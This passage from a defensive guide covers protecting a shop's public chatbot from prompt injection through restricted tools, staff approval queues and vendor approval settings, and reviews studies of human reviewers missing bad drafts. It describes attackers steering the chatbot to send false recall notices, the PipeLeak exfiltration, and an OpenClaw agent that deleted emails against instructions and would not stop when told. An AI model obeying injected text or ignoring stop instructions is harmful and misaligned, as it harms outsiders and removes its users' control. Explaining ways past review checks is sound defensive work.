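The other prototype uses a language model to rewrite a tool's instructions. The model adds general rules, such as ignoring requests to change the tool's arguments, and specific ones, such as using only the listed Slack channel. This change lowered attack success by 40 to 75% in the researchers' experiments. If it had the same effect on the 38% success rate for ordinary messages to the notification tool, between 9% and 23% of attacks would still work. The attack on that tool had to make it post a message in the #general channel. If code had fixed the channel in advance, the attack would have failed every time, regardless of the tool's instructions.

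### Detectors and filters

Detectors, like the classifiers and judging models that contestants faced in LLMail-Inject, estimate whether a text contains an injected instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that detectors make attacks harder, since the attacker has to deceive both the chatbot and the detector, but don't guarantee protection. In tests, attackers who revise their attempts in response to a defence have repeatedly got past detectors that did well against fixed sets of attacks.

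Detectors also stop honest customers. Suppose 1,000 people use the bicycle shop's chatbot in a month and two of them are attackers. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations would probably flag both attackers and about ten honest customers. If the software blocks everyone it flags, most of the people it blocks will be honest customers.

A filter that keeps the chatbot to its subject can miss unrelated requests. In the furniture shop example, a classifier decides whether each message as a whole is about furniture, so a visitor can get an unrelated request past it by including a question about a sofa in the same message.

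Detectors are more useful where a mistake does little harm. They can screen website text before it enters the chatbot's knowledge base, switch off email for a suspicious session while the chat continues, or alert an employee to a visitor who repeatedly attempts an attack. If a detector misses an attack, the restrictions on recipients and content still apply.

### The bicycle shop's new tool

Larkfield's original tool let the model fill in the recipient, subject and body. Its replacement, send_service_info, lets the model fill in one value, the name of a service. The shop's server supplies the session, which the model cannot change:

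```
def send_service_info(service, session):
    address = session.confirmed_address
    if address is None:
        return "No confirmed address. Show the confirmation form."
    if service not in PRICE_LIST:
        return "Unknown service."
    if over_limit(session.visitor, address):
        return "Limit reached. Suggest phoning the shop."

    price, days = PRICE_LIST[service]
    log(session, service, address)
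    send_mail(
        sender   = "assistant@chat.larkfield.example",
        reply_to = "support@larkfield.example",
        to       = address,
        subject  = "Service prices at Larkfield Cycles",
        body     = TEMPLATE.format(service=service, price=price, days=days)
    )
    return "Sent."
```

When Ines asks the chatbot to email her the price of a basic service, it shows her the confirmation form. She enters her address, copies the code from her inbox, and receives the same information as before. The price now comes from the shop's list, so the model cannot get it wrong.

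If Viktor types the woman's address into the form, she gets a short message with a code and advice to ignore it if she did not ask for one. Even if he phoned her and persuaded her to read him the code, he could only make the tool send her the price of a bicycle service.

The new tool is less capable than the old one. If Ines asks whether the shop can fit a child seat to her bicycle, the chatbot can answer in the chat window but can't email the answer because it has no template for it. The owner can write a template if enough customers ask, or have an employee approve individual replies.

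## Holding each message until staff approve it

Ines still wants an emailed answer about the child seat, and Larkfield Cycles has no template for it. The shop could let the chatbot draft a reply for an employee to check. This requires staff approval, which is a rule enforced outside the model that no message goes out until an employee has accepted it. With this rule in place, the chatbot can draft an answer to almost any question.

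### Visitor confirmation and staff approval

Many platforms for building agents can pause before a tool runs and ask for confirmation, but they often ask the person in the chat. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, a guide to Amazon's Bedrock agents, recommends this as a safeguard against prompt injection through harmful text in the data an agent retrieves. A user who asked for a price list would probably notice if the agent asked her to approve an email to someone she didn't know.

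Asking visitors to confirm emails has some value on a public website too. If a planted review made the chatbot try to email Ines's conversation to a stranger, she could refuse. She might also notice a typo in her own address. But Viktor would confirm his false recall notice because he asked for it, and neither the shop nor the woman who receives it would have a say.

The business software company Creatio offers both kinds of approval in one setting. With "self-confirmation", the user chatting with the agent approves the action. The default, "delegated approval", sends the request to someone else. A public chatbot that writes free text needs delegated approval, with an employee as the approver. The shop can still ask visitors to check their own details first.

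### From draft to sent email

For Ines's question about the child seat, the procedure has six steps:

1. The model calls a tool named draft_reply and supplies only the body of the email. The tool cannot send anything.
2. Code adds the sender, the fixed subject and the address that Ines has confirmed, and runs the usual checks for line breaks, HTML and links.
3. The software puts the finished message in the draft queue, the list of unsent messages waiting for staff approval.
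4. An employee opens the message on an internal page and reads it together with the conversation that led to it.
5. The employee approves, edits or rejects it.
6. A separate program, which holds the only credential for sending the shop's chatbot email, sends exactly the message that the employee approved.

The chatbot and the sending program need separate credentials. If the chatbot could log in to the mail service, an attacker who controlled its tools could send messages without staff approval. Mailbox permissions can enforce part of this separation in Microsoft 365, but not in Gmail.

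The employee needs to see the complete message as the recipient will see it, including every address in the To, Cc, Bcc and Reply-To fields, the attachments and the full destination of each link. A summary by the model is not enough, because whatever misled the model may also have shaped the summary. Security testers have shown that an attacker can make a reviewer see different content from what the model reads or acts on. The review page should therefore display the stored message, with any HTML escaped.

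Staff need to see the conversation as much as the message. Viktor's recall notice is polite and well written, and an employee who saw only the draft might assume that the owner had heard from the manufacturer. With the conversation, the employee could see that an anonymous visitor was the only source for the recall and the phone number. A useful review page would also mark the statements in the draft that match the shop's records, so that the employee can concentrate on the rest.

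### One approval for one exact message

Suppose an employee approves the reply about the child seat, and Ines then asks the chatbot to add something about brakes. If the model can revise the draft without cancelling the approval, the chatbot can send a version that the employee never approved. An attacker could exploit this by getting a harmless draft approved and then changing it.

Approval must therefore lapse after any change, however small. Stevens (2026), in *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do*, recommends binding each approval to one specific request and recording the decision, so that the control still works when an injection has already fooled the model. Software can do this with a fingerprint, a short value computed from the recipients and the entire message. If anyone alters a single character, the fingerprint changes. The sending program for the bicycle shop might look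 like this:

```
def send_approved(draft_id):
    draft    = load_draft(draft_id)
    approval = load_approval(draft_id)

    if approval is None or approval.decision != "approve":
        return "Not approved."
    if approval.fingerprint != fingerprint(draft.recipients, draft.message):
        return "Changed since approval."
    if now() > approval.expires:
        return "Approval expired."
    if not mark_used(approval):
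        return "Already used."

    mail_service.send(draft.recipients, draft.message)
```

If an employee edits the draft, their approval applies to the edited version, which has its own fingerprint. Approvals expire because circumstances outside the message can change, such as a price that rises while a mail service fault delays an approved email. The last check allows each approval to be used only once, so a double click cannot send two emails. If the mail service fails after that check, the email stays unsent until somebody approves it again.

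The program does not send a draft that nobody has reviewed. If it sent drafts that staff had not reviewed in time, an attacker could get a message through by writing to the chatbot at three in the morning or by submitting so many requests that the staff fell behind. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* likewise advises that agents doing cybersecurity work should not act if a review times out or nobody is available to do it.

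Ines still gets poor service if she hears nothing. After an hour, the software could alert a second employee, an approach the tutorial site Adam the Automator recommends for business approvals in general. The chatbot should also tell Ines that an employee will check the answer and send it, because "I have emailed you" would be false at that point.

### Summer Yue's inbox

The owner can't rely on a sentence in the system prompt, such as "never send an email until an employee has approved it", to replace this work. Such a sentence can fail even without an attacker, as an incident in February 2026 shows.

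Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, used an agent called OpenClaw to tidy her email. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software shortens the earlier part of a session to make room for more. The shortened version no longer contained her instruction, and the agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

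Yue told the agent to stop, but it continued. She could not halt it from her phone and had to rush to the computer where it was running. This is her own account, supported by screenshots. Her explanation that compaction removed the instruction is plausible, although nobody else seems to have examined the session.

Afterwards the agent apologised and saved a "hard rule" in its memory file that it must show its plan and get explicit approval first. Like the earlier instruction, this rule is text that the model reads, so the agent could lose or disregard it too. A mail system setting that let the agent read email but not delete it would have worked even if the agent lost or disregarded the instruction.

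A visitor to a public chatbot can make a conversation as long as the software allows, so he may be able to cause compaction deliberately. The draft queue would keep the effect on email small, because a model that had lost the rule could write a strange draft but couldn't send it. Yue's run to her computer also suggests that the shop needs an off switch that works whatever the chatbot does. If the sending program runs separately, an employee can stop it from any device and leave the drafts where they are.

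### Approval features in developer tools

OpenAI and LangChain, a company whose software many developers use to build agents, both provide code that pauses a tool call, but neither supplies a finished approval system for a shop's staff.

In OpenAI's version, the developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the software records the call without running it and returns a list of pending calls to the company's application. The application approves or rejects each one and then resumes the run. It can store the paused run in a database, so an employee can answer hours later. OpenAI's software does not determine who answers, and according to its guide, "a person or policy" can do so. The guide's sample code uses a loop that approves every pending call automatically. This is enough for a demonstration, but if a developer copied it into a real product, nobody would review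 the calls before they ran.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the manual for the same toolkit, contains a sample email tool with the same three open fields as the bicycle shop's original tool. Its approval rule pauses the call only if the subject contains the word "spam". This too is only a demonstration, but it shows how little a rule about wording can achieve, since Viktor's notice would go out without approval. The manual also describes an "always approve" option that covers the same tool for the rest of the run. If staff chose that option when approving a harmless email, a harmful one could later go out without their review.

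LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop* says a reviewer can approve a tool call, edit its arguments, reject it, or respond in the tool's place. Responding is meant for tools that ask a person a question. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the model receives the response as a successful result. If an employee used it to decline to send Ines's email, the chatbot could tell her that the email was on its way.

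Developers can also write a rule that decides which calls need review, and LangChain runs this rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer requires review, LangChain runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose the shop requires review only after the chatbot has sent 50 emails in a day. If an employee rejects the 51st just before midnight and the agent resumes just after, the count has reset to zero and the rejected email goes out. LangChain documents this behaviour and tells developers that the rule must give the same result both times.

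Resuming the model after the decision causes some of the other difficulties. LangChain advises reviewers to keep edits small, because a heavily changed call can lead the model to reconsider and run the tool again. Both toolkits can pass the reviewer's reason for a rejection back to the model, which could repeat it in the chat, so a fraudster might see an employee's note that the request looks like last week's fraud. OpenAI adds that a company that updates its software while approvals are pending may have to keep the old version for them. The bicycle shop's design avoids most of these problems by storing a finished email instead of a paused agent and leaving everything after the draft to ordinary software.

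### Approval features in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio can ask chat users for confirmation, and it also offers staff approval in agent flows, which are automated sequences of steps that an agent can start. Microsoft says an approval can have several stages, with conditions that approve, reject or skip a stage. A builder could use these to send replies about refunds to the owner for approval and other replies to any employee. Microsoft's *Introducing request for information in Copilot Studio agent flows* describes a related function that pauses the flow and emails chosen reviewers a request for information. This is useful when a draft lacks a fact, such as whether a certain child seat fits Ines's bicycle.

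An attacker could send an employee a fake approval request. To prevent this kind of spoofing, Microsoft's component for sending approval requests always shows who created the flow, according to its reference page, *Human in the loop*.

A product setting labelled "approval" may let a model decide instead of a person. Microsoft (2025) introduced AI approvals, in which a model decides at one stage of the approval flow. Such a stage could filter out poor drafts before an employee reads them, but in an attack this model would also be reading text that the attacker has influenced.

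A newer feature, which Microsoft listed as still in development in September 2026, may be easier to set up. The roadmap entry (Microsoft, 2026) describes a switch that makes a chosen tool, such as one that sends email, wait for human approval regardless of the agent's instructions. This would have protected Yue's inbox. However, the approval request appears in the channel where the agent is deployed. That works in Microsoft Teams, where the user is an employee, but in a website's chat window the visitor could be the one asked to approve the email. The approver can also approve the tool for the whole session, which has the same weakness as OpenAI's "always approve".

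### Salesforce's default for email

Human confirmation was optional when Capsule Security published PipeLeak, the attack in which Salesforce's Agentforce emailed out sales leads. Claw Times reported in April 2026, citing a Salesforce spokesperson via VentureBeat, that Salesforce had since made confirmation the default for email actions. VentureBeat originally reported only that Salesforce recommended human approval, and according to Claw Times, the spokesperson's statement came after VentureBeat's article was published. The Claw Times report is weak evidence on its own because the site also misreported Microsoft's patch for ShareLeak.

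The report fits what Salesforce had done before. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record that in August 2025 the company turned on confirmation for ten standard Agentforce actions, citing prompt injection. These include actions that cancel orders, reset passwords and change customers' contact details, but none that sends a free-form email. Salesforce probably did extend the policy to email after PipeLeak, since that would have been an obvious next step, but its 2025 advisories are not proof that it did.

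Even if the report is correct, the default doesn't cover every action. Salesforce's 2025 change covered its standard actions and left customers to configure their own. *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, a 2026 assessment by the security vendor Adversa AI, still describes custom actions that can send email without confirmation unless the operator turns confirmation on for each one.

Who confirms an email depends on the type of agent. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* distinguishes employee-facing agents from service agents, which a company's customers use. In PipeLeak, an employee had asked about a sales lead, so a confirmation request would have shown that employee an unexpected email to an outsider. For service agents, the 2025 advisory says the agent will "ask you to confirm", where "you" appears to mean the person in the chat. With the same setting, Viktor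 would then decide whether his notice was sent.

Confirmation for email also does nothing about other ways out. In SalesBleed, which Infosecurity Magazine reported in September, the data left through web addresses.

A company that relies on a confirmation setting should test it rather than trust the vendor's older statements. Salesforce wrote in a 2024 guide that its assistant for employees never sends an email without first letting the user review it, but PipeLeak later made an Agentforce agent send email without the employee seeing any sign of it. To test the setting, the company can try to send itself an email through the chatbot and see who gets the confirmation request.

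| Product | How an employee can approve an email | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's toolkit | The company's own application shows the paused call to staff | That a person decides, and that no approval covers later emails |
| LangChain | The same | That the review rule gives the same result when the agent resumes |
| Copilot Studio | An agent flow sends a request to chosen staff | That no AI stage gives the final approval and no request goes to the visitor |
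| Agentforce | The employee using an internal agent confirms the action | Custom actions, and who gets the request in a customer-facing agent |

### Does approval defeat the purpose of automation?

Capsule Security objected to Salesforce's advice on the grounds that an agent whose every step needs approval is hardly an agent. The same objection could be raised against the draft queue. In *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*, Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, added that the person would just be clicking through the agent's actions.

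This is a fair description of approving everything. An agent may look up a price, search the website and check the calendar before it answers one question, and an employee who had to approve each step could answer faster himself. But a company can require approval only for actions that affect outsiders and cannot be undone. The same article recommends human approval for external messages as an interim control. In its February 2026 list of common mistakes, Microsoft also recommends approval only for high-risk operations.

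The bicycle shop's chatbot would still answer immediately in the chat window, without supervision. Only customers who want a free-text answer by email would have to wait. The chatbot also saves work on those emails, because employees can usually check a draft faster than they can write one.

Paz's remark about clicking is harder to answer. An employee who approves drafts without reading them delays the emails and creates a record of approval, but does little to protect the company. Reviewers also miss errors even when they are looking for them. How useful approval is therefore depends on how many drafts each person has to read.

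### The cost of reading every draft

Suppose a company's chatbot has 400 conversations a day, 15% of them need an email, and an employee takes 90 seconds to check each draft.

400 × 0.15 = 60 drafts a day

60 × 90 seconds = 5,400 seconds = 90 minutes

If an hour of staff time costs €25, checking costs €37.50 a day, or about 63 cents per email. Writing the same 60 emails from scratch at five minutes each would take five hours. A bicycle shop with 20 conversations a day would have three drafts to check, which would take less than five minutes.

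The result depends most on the time per draft. Ninety seconds is enough to read a short conversation and check a price against a list, but not to find out whether a part fits a particular frame. At three minutes per draft, the daily total doubles to three hours.

Customers also write more at some times than others, and some write at night. Over an eight-hour day, 60 drafts average seven or eight an hour, or about 11 minutes of work. If an employee empties the queue once an hour, a customer waits half an hour on average during opening hours and until morning otherwise. The chat window can give a provisional answer in the meantime.

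An attacker could fill the queue with false requests. Two hundred would add five hours of reading, so the limits on messages per visitor and per address have to apply to drafts too. A flood would delay emails to honest customers but wouldn't let fraudulent ones through, because unread drafts stay unsent.

### Risk tiers, sampling and delayed sending

A company that finds 90 minutes too much can have staff read only some of the messages. The table compares full review with three ways of doing this, for the same 60 emails a day. It assumes that templates could cover 40 of them.

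| Arrangement | Staff time per day | What happens to one false recall notice |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 90 minutes | It stays in the queue until an employee decides |
| Review by risk tier | 30 minutes | The same, because it is free text |
| Sampling 10% after sending | 9 minutes | The woman receives it, and there is a 10% chance that an employee reads it later |
| Sending after a 30-minute delay | Up to 90 minutes | The woman receives it unless an employee cancels it in time |

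Matching the level of review to each message's risk makes the best use of staff time. Emails that code builds entirely from a template and the company's records, like the service prices Ines received, go to a confirmed address without review. An employee reads all free text before it is sent. Messages that promise money or warn of a danger could need the owner's approval, and messages to an unconfirmed address would not be sent.

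The sorting has to use facts that code can check, such as whether the message came from a template, who will receive it and whether it has an attachment. Sorting by meaning is much less reliable. A list of words such as "refund" and "recall" would miss a notice that the customer's brakes "need to come back to us", and a model that sorts drafts by risk can be manipulated in the same way as the model that wrote them. It is safe to use a word list or a model to move a message to a stricter tier, but not to exempt it from review.

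Sampling after sending cannot protect the first recipient. It can reveal a campaign, however. If an employee reads a random 10% of sent emails, the chance of finding at least one of *n* fraudulent ones is

1 − 0.9^*n*

The chance that sampling catches a fault is 65% for ten emails and 88% for twenty. Sampling is therefore a reasonable check on the template tier, where a single wrong email does little harm but a fault in the price list could affect every customer.

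Reading the first conversations in full also shows a company which questions come up most often. When Salesforce introduced Agentforce in its own customer support, it offered the agent to only 10% of logged-in users in the first week. That produced fewer than 150 conversations, which the team read by hand. A shop could likewise start by reviewing every email, and write templates for the most common questions. A high approval rate alone is a poor reason to stop reviewing a type of message, because careless reviewers also approve nearly everything.

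With delayed sending, an email goes out unless an employee objects in time, whereas full review holds it until an employee approves it. If employees read every message during the delay, they spend the same 90 minutes as with full review. Delayed sending saves time only on messages that nobody reads, and an attacker can choose an hour when nobody is reading. It makes more sense for emails that lose their value when they are late and do little harm when they are wrong, such as a reminder that the workshop closes at six.

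## Studies of whether reviewers catch bad drafts

A draft queue stops Viktor's false recall notice only if the employee who opens the draft sees that something is wrong. Studies of support staff checking AI drafts are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where AI models draft replies to patients and doctors review them before sending.

### Doctors and AI-drafted replies

In a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors. One draft misspelled a medication and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies, a possible blood clot and a dangerous complication of diabetes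 in a child.

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts containing four errors. The average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors. Even so, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without edits. At least 65% missed each error, so some must have changed the wording and left the error in place. A company therefore can't tell from its edit log whether employees are checking the facts. The sample was small and no real patient was at risk, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a result this poor is unlikely to be due to chance.

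In an earlier study, *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had six cancer specialists answer invented patient messages themselves and then edit drafts by GPT-4. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were also much closer in content to the original drafts than to the doctors' own replies. Chen and colleagues suspected that doctors were adopting the model's assessment instead of using the model to express their own. The doctors judged that 7.1% of the drafts they assessed could cause severe harm if sent unedited.

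In real clinics, however, doctors ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of them. One reason may be that the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found low use in real-world pilots, and clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts they used. Low use is compatible with the simulation's results, because a doctor can reject many drafts as unhelpful and still miss an error in one that reads well.

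Editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, according to an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). A shop that plans for 90 seconds per draft should time its own staff before relying on that figure.

### Approval rates for AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Anthropic suspects many users approve by reflex.

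The approval rate alone can't show whether users read the requests they approve. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97%. If one in 1,000 of a shop's drafts is hostile, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% and someone who never reads anything approves 100%. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they read some requests. But people may reject a plan because they want the work done differently.

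A better test is to plant a bad request and count how many reviewers notice. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so employees who are responsible for their company's email would probably do better. The decline over a session is more worrying for a support desk, because it suggests that a reviewer becomes less careful as requests accumulate.

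Anthropic's automated check would not be a good substitute for staff approval at the bicycle shop, because it tests whether an action fits what the user wants, and on a public website Viktor is the user.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms after showing them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

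| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced groups did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. If a chatbot drafts correct answers about opening hours for months, its reviewers could come to trust it in the same way before it drafts its first false recall notice.

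Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician, and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that doctors who received correct advice scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%.

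*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. The four that did not find it all used experts doing familiar work. The survey suggests that lack of incentive explains much of the bias. However, the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation were also experts doing familiar work, and they missed most of the errors. Expertise probably reduces the bias without reliably preventing it.

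### Missing what is rare

People also overlook things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had participants search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

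A common explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes much of the effect to lapses of attention instead.

The effect also occurs among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 images in one sitting, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed during normal work, so those seven were not too faint to see.

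Results can be much worse for very rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of an airport security game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Rarity also mattered in an experiment with 300 emails per person, where attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they made up 5% or 20%.

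### From clinics to a support desk

The direction of these findings probably carries over to a support desk, but the percentages may not. Finding a tumour mostly requires seeing it, whereas an employee has to judge whether a sentence is true. The employee's job can be easier, because a false recall notice makes a claim that the employee can look up, while the doctor had to notice something missing to catch the two emergencies in the medical drafts.

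Support staff may be better or worse than doctors at catching bad drafts. A mechanic at Larkfield Cycles knows at once that the shop never offered 60-day refunds, while a temporary worker at an outsourced call centre may have less information about the company than the chatbot does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so results from one support desk may not apply to another.

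The most important difference is that an attacker causes errors on purpose. Some of a model's accidental mistakes are absurd enough to stand out, but Viktor chooses a believable story, can add details that make it urgent and can submit it when the queue is longest. None of the medical studies involved someone trying to get past the reviewer, so their results may be too optimistic for hostile drafts.

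### How many hostile drafts get through

A company with 60 drafts a day and 250 working days a year has 15,000 drafts to review. Suppose that one in 1,000 is hostile and that reviewers catch 60% of those:

15,000 × 1/1,000 = 15 hostile drafts

15 × (1 − 0.60) = 6 hostile emails sent

Nobody has measured either rate for a company's chatbot, so both are assumptions, and the table shows results for different values of each. The 33% column uses the rate at which doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught faulty drafts, and the 14% column uses the rate for Anthropic's testers.

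| Assumed share of hostile drafts | Hostile drafts a year | Sent if staff catch 90% | Sent if 60% | Sent if 33% | Sent if 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 150 | 15 | 60 | about 100 | about 129 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 1.5 | 6 | about 10 | about 13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.6 | about 1 | about 1.3 |

Staff will probably catch a smaller share of hostile drafts if those drafts become rarer. Suppose they catch 90% when one draft in 100 is hostile but only 60% when one in 1,000 is. The number of attacks then falls from 150 to 15, but the number that get through falls only from 15 to six. A filter that removes obvious attacks before they reach the queue could therefore make staff less alert, but it is still worth using because fewer hostile emails go out in total.

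An attacker can also try again. If each draft has a 40% chance of approval and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three is approved is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. An employee who rejects a draft as fraudulent should therefore be able to block the visitor and warn colleagues about the story the visitor used.

Even at a 60% catch rate, staff stop nine of the 15 hostile emails. But the six false recall notices that still go out each year are too many for a shop to rely on approval alone. The case for confirming addresses in code is strong, partly because fatigue doesn't affect an automated check.

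### Planted test drafts

Airports in many countries insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tell screeners afterwards whether they spotted the fakes. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, planted targets followed by feedback raised detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms.

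In another, all the planted targets were of one type, and the students got no better at finding the other type. A shop that plants only false recall notices may therefore teach its staff to spot those but not invented discounts or changed bank details. The test drafts need to vary and to include new frauds as they appear.

Chen and Howe (2016) reported less encouraging results in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They compared planting targets with adding a second reader, at equal workload, and found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell targets from harmless shapes. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people reported more real targets but also more false ones. That might be acceptable for a support desk, where a false alarm delays a legitimate email by a few minutes.

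The experiments used far more planted targets than a company would. In those by Becker and colleagues, planted targets made up between a sixth and a quarter of the trials. One test draft a day among 60 real ones would take about six hours a year to read, but might do little to keep staff alert.

Planting bad drafts would still be useful for measuring the catch rate, which the owner can put in the table. If staff catch 12 of 20 planted drafts, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. After 250 drafts the estimate would be much more precise. The sending program has to discard every planted draft, even one that an employee approves.

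### Showing which claims have a source

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is the nearest test of a review page that shows which statements have a source. Reviewers checked whether filings met legal requirements in court cases where the defendant had not responded. When an AI assistant pointed them to the relevant passages, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and their reviews took 24% to 34% less time.

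The assistant showed reviewers where supporting evidence existed, but a help desk would mainly want to know where it is missing. The shop should also count only its own records as sources. Viktor's message contains the recall and the phone number, so software that accepted the conversation as a source would mark both as supported.

A warning based on other models' ratings has also helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors who could consult ChatGPT, which gave wrong advice in half of the cases. Some doctors also saw a note about ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). At a support desk, such a light could flag the model's own mistakes, but a green light would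 be less reliable during an attack, because the attack could mislead the other models too.

### Second reviewers and smaller queues

If two employees each caught 60% of hostile drafts independently, together they would catch 84%, and 2.4 of the 15 would go out instead of six. In practice, both may miss the same drafts. Chen and Howe cite earlier experiments in which a second searcher tended to miss what the first had missed. Kunar and colleagues list double reading among the methods that have worked, while Becker and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. Since a second reader doubles the staff time, a small company might use one only for its riskiest drafts.

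Experiments that slowed participants down, by making them wait before answering or showing them an image in two halves, mostly failed to reduce the rare-target effect. Reminding people why the work matters is easier, and some evidence supports it. In one of Kunar and colleagues' experiments, untrained participants missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task, although signing a pledge to do their best had not helped with the same kind of images.

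Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 requests, which is a reason to limit how many drafts one person reads in a row. A reviewer who cleared the queue once an hour, with seven or eight drafts each time, would stay well below that number in each session. Nobody seems to have tested such a limit on email drafts, so the right number is a guess.

Templates are a more useful way to shorten the queue. If they cover 40 of the 60 daily emails, staff read 5,000 drafts a year instead of 15,000. The 15 hostile drafts are free text and stay in the queue, so their share rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 333 without the shop planting any hostile drafts.
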